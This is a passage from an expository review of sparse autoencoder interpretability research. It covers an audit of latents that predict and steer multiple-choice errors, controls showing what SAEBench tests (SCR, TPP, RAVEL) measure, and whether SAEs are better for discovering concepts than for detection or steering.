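Classifiers that used latents at the last token of the prompt predicted errors with an average AUROC of 0.715. AUROC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random wrong answer as more likely to be wrong than a random right one, so chance is 0.5. But the choice of latents made little difference. An adapted version of an existing method, HalluSAE, chose 100 latents partly by how directly their decoder directions affect the answer. It reached 0.775, while sets of 100 random active latents reached 0.761. Information about errors therefore seems to be spread over many latents, so being able to predict errors is little evidence about any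 one of them.

Some latents may predict errors because they track the format of the question. To find these, Nourbakhsh and colleagues varied the prompt template and the order of the answers. They scored each latent on how much its activation depended on the template, the order, the letter of the correct answer, and general properties of the text. They then narrowed down the latents in several steps:

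1. They ranked 81,304 candidates by how well they predicted errors, confidence and related measures.
2. They kept the 2,205 that passed the format checks and gave consistent evidence in at least two datasets.
3. They took the best 300 and selected 55 whose decoder directions had a consistent or large direct effect on the answer letters.

They changed these latents one at a time, on the question tokens, the answer-option tokens or the last token. They set each latent to zero or to its average, or raised it by one, two or four standard deviations. As a control, they did the same to randomly chosen active latents.

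| | Interventions | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers made wrong | Average size of margin change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected, question | 21,110 | 16 | 17 | 0.158 |
| Random, question | 15,150 | 1 | 9 | 0.135 |
| Selected, options | 20,170 | 19 | 19 | 0.216 |
| Random, options | 13,395 | 7 | 4 | 0.159 |
| Selected, last token | 2,500 | 2 | 9 | 0.154 |
| Random, last token | 9,950 | 18 | 22 | 0.237 |
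| HalluSAE, last token | 3,650 | 5 | 9 | 1.760 |

Across questions and answer options combined, the selected latents changed the margin by 0.187 on average, 28% more than random latents did. They corrected 0.19% of the wrong answers, compared with 0.06% for random latents. Both differences were statistically distinguishable from zero. But the selected latents didn't improve accuracy, because they corrected 35 answers and made 36 right answers wrong. At the last token, random latents had the larger effect. Once the researchers adjusted for the size of each change and its context, the selected latents clearly changed the margin more than random ones only for the answer options.

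The selected latents thus influenced the answers somewhat more, but changing them didn't reliably move the model towards the correct answer. The direction of the effects also sometimes changed when the researchers reworded the prompt or reordered the answers. Most of these latents therefore probably don't represent a general cause of errors. An error could still have a cause spread over several latents, which changing one latent at a time wouldn't reveal.

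The HalluSAE row shows that a large effect isn't enough either. These latents changed the margin about seven times as much as random ones but didn't correct a detectably larger share of errors. About 95% of them failed the format check in every setting where the method selected them. They were active on a median of 58% of prompts, compared with about 0.13% for the selected and random latents at the last token. They may affect how the model chooses a letter regardless of the question.

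The effect of steering was not proportional to the strength of the intervention. Raising a selected latent by one standard deviation changed the margin by 0.164 on average over questions and options, and raising it by four changed the margin by 0.268, only 1.6 times as much. The effect grew steadily with the strength of the intervention in only about half of the cases. The prompts were those on which each latent was already strongest, so the largest increases probably took many latents beyond their usual range.

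### Do benchmarks measure use?

Developers of new SAE designs often compare them with Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a suite of tests for SAEs trained on language models. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* by David Chanin examines six of these tests, three of which change latents:

- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) is the test mentioned earlier that ablates latents to remove a classifier's gender bias.
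- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) ablates the latents that matter most to a classifier for one profession and checks whether classifiers for other professions still work.
- RAVEL tests whether latents can edit one fact that the language model gives, such as the country of a city, without changing others.

Only RAVEL measures what the language model predicts. SCR and TPP measure how a separate classifier responds, so a good score on either doesn't show that the latents affect the language model's output.

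SCR also fails as a measure of how good an SAE is. On the synthetic data by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, the oracle should score best because it has the true directions and exact feature values. But with the standard ten latents ablated, it scored below 11 of 35 trained SAEs. One possible reason is that a perfect SAE may need only one or two latents for the unwanted property, so ablating ten also removes unrelated features.

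At that setting, SCR was somewhat useful for comparing the SAEs, since its scores had a rank correlation of 0.65 with the accuracy of their decoder directions. The negative correlations mentioned earlier appear when the test ablates more latents (−0.15 with 100 and −0.64 with 500). On variants of the synthetic data, the correlation ranged from −0.10 to 0.90 even at the standard setting. At its own standard setting, TPP had essentially no correlation with the accuracy of the directions. When it ablated 50 or more latents, its score fell as SAEs trained for longer.

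Baker and Li got opposite results from two tests, SCR and TPP, when they compared a variational SAE with a TopK SAE on Pythia-70M. The variational SAE had only 1,474 latents in use, so they reduced the TopK dictionary to the same number. The variational SAE then scored higher on SCR (0.102 to 0.020) but lower on TPP (0.106 to 0.191), so reporting either test alone would have supported a confident conclusion about which SAE was better.

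Chanin also ran a control that shows what each test measures. He shuffled the decoder directions of an SAE trained on Gemma-2-2B, so each latent activated on the same inputs but added the wrong vector to the reconstruction. In a second control, he gave the SAE random weights and tuned it to the same L0.

| | Trained SAE | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
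| Sparse probing, larger version | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Automatic interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| SCR | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |

Shuffling didn't affect the first three tests, which confirms that they depend only on when latents activate. They can support claims about correlation, but they can't show that a latent affects the network, because it does so through its decoder direction.

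RAVEL passes this control, and Chanin found that its score for leaving other facts unchanged varied little between repeated runs. However, he couldn't compare RAVEL with ground truth, because the synthetic data include no language model whose predictions could change. RAVEL is the only one of the six tests that measures an effect on the network, and nobody has checked it in this way. In the earlier experiments with restricted SAEs, a decoder that stayed close to its random starting directions also did this kind of editing as well as a fully trained one.

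### Discovery and action

Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are better for discovering unknown concepts than for acting on known ones. They count detecting mentions of dogs in a text, or making a model flatter users less, as acting on known concepts. An example of discovery is finding out which properties of news headlines attract readers. The answer may be a familiar concept, such as surprise, but the researcher doesn't know that beforehand.

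The best evidence for their position comes from comparisons with other methods. Peng and colleagues describe a study by Kantamneni and colleagues in which, across 113 tasks, classifiers based on SAE latents did no better than classifiers trained directly on h. In a study by Wu and colleagues, several simple methods detected 500 known concepts better than an SAE did, and prompting and fine-tuning were better at steering. SAEs did better in a test of discovery by Movva and colleagues, who trained them on text embeddings and selected latents that predicted an outcome, such as the popularity of headlines. This method produced more hypotheses that were statistically significant than topic models, language model prompts and other baselines did, and raters found its hypotheses more helpful.

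Peng and colleagues attribute the poor detection results to the fact that an SAE's reconstruction can't contain more information than h. This limit doesn't determine how well a classifier will do in practice, because a good code can make a property easier to learn from a few examples even if it loses some information. Kantamneni and colleagues also tested small datasets and noisy labels, where this advantage should have appeared, and didn't find it. The result is therefore worse for SAEs than the limit on information alone would imply.

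The argument for using latents to discover concepts is stronger than the argument for using them in detection or steering. Once a latent suggests a concept, researchers can label texts for that concept and test the hypothesis without using the latent again. A latent that misses half of the surprising headlines can still lead someone to the idea that surprise matters, but the same error directly harms detection or steering. This kind of discovery needs only a rough correlation between the latent and the concept, whether or not the language model uses the feature.

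Showing that a network uses a feature takes more evidence than an active latent. Peng and colleagues give an example from Lindsey and colleagues, who used a method closely related to SAEs to study a language model writing a rhyming couplet. A latent for "rabbit" was active at the end of the first line, before the model had begun the second line, which would end in that word. This suggested that the model had planned the rhyme, and the researchers confirmed it with interventions. Without the interventions, the latent would have shown only that information about rabbits was present.

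The multiple-choice audit is harder to explain by the distinction between known and unknown concepts. Nourbakhsh and colleagues did not know beforehand which concepts lead to wrong answers, so their search was a form of discovery. It found many latents that predicted errors but few that could correct them. The mixed record of SAEs may therefore depend less on whether the concept was known beforehand than on whether the task needs only a correlation or also a causal effect. Peng and colleagues themselves accept that SAEs have had some success with known concepts, including in steering, when researchers choose the latents carefully.

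Checking discovered concepts removes false discoveries, but it can't reveal concepts for which the SAE has no latent. SAEs often miss rare features or learn different ones when trained with a new seed. A missing latent matters little to someone who wants a few good hypotheses about headlines, but it matters much more to someone searching a language model for unknown dangerous behaviour, who would have no sign that anything was missing.
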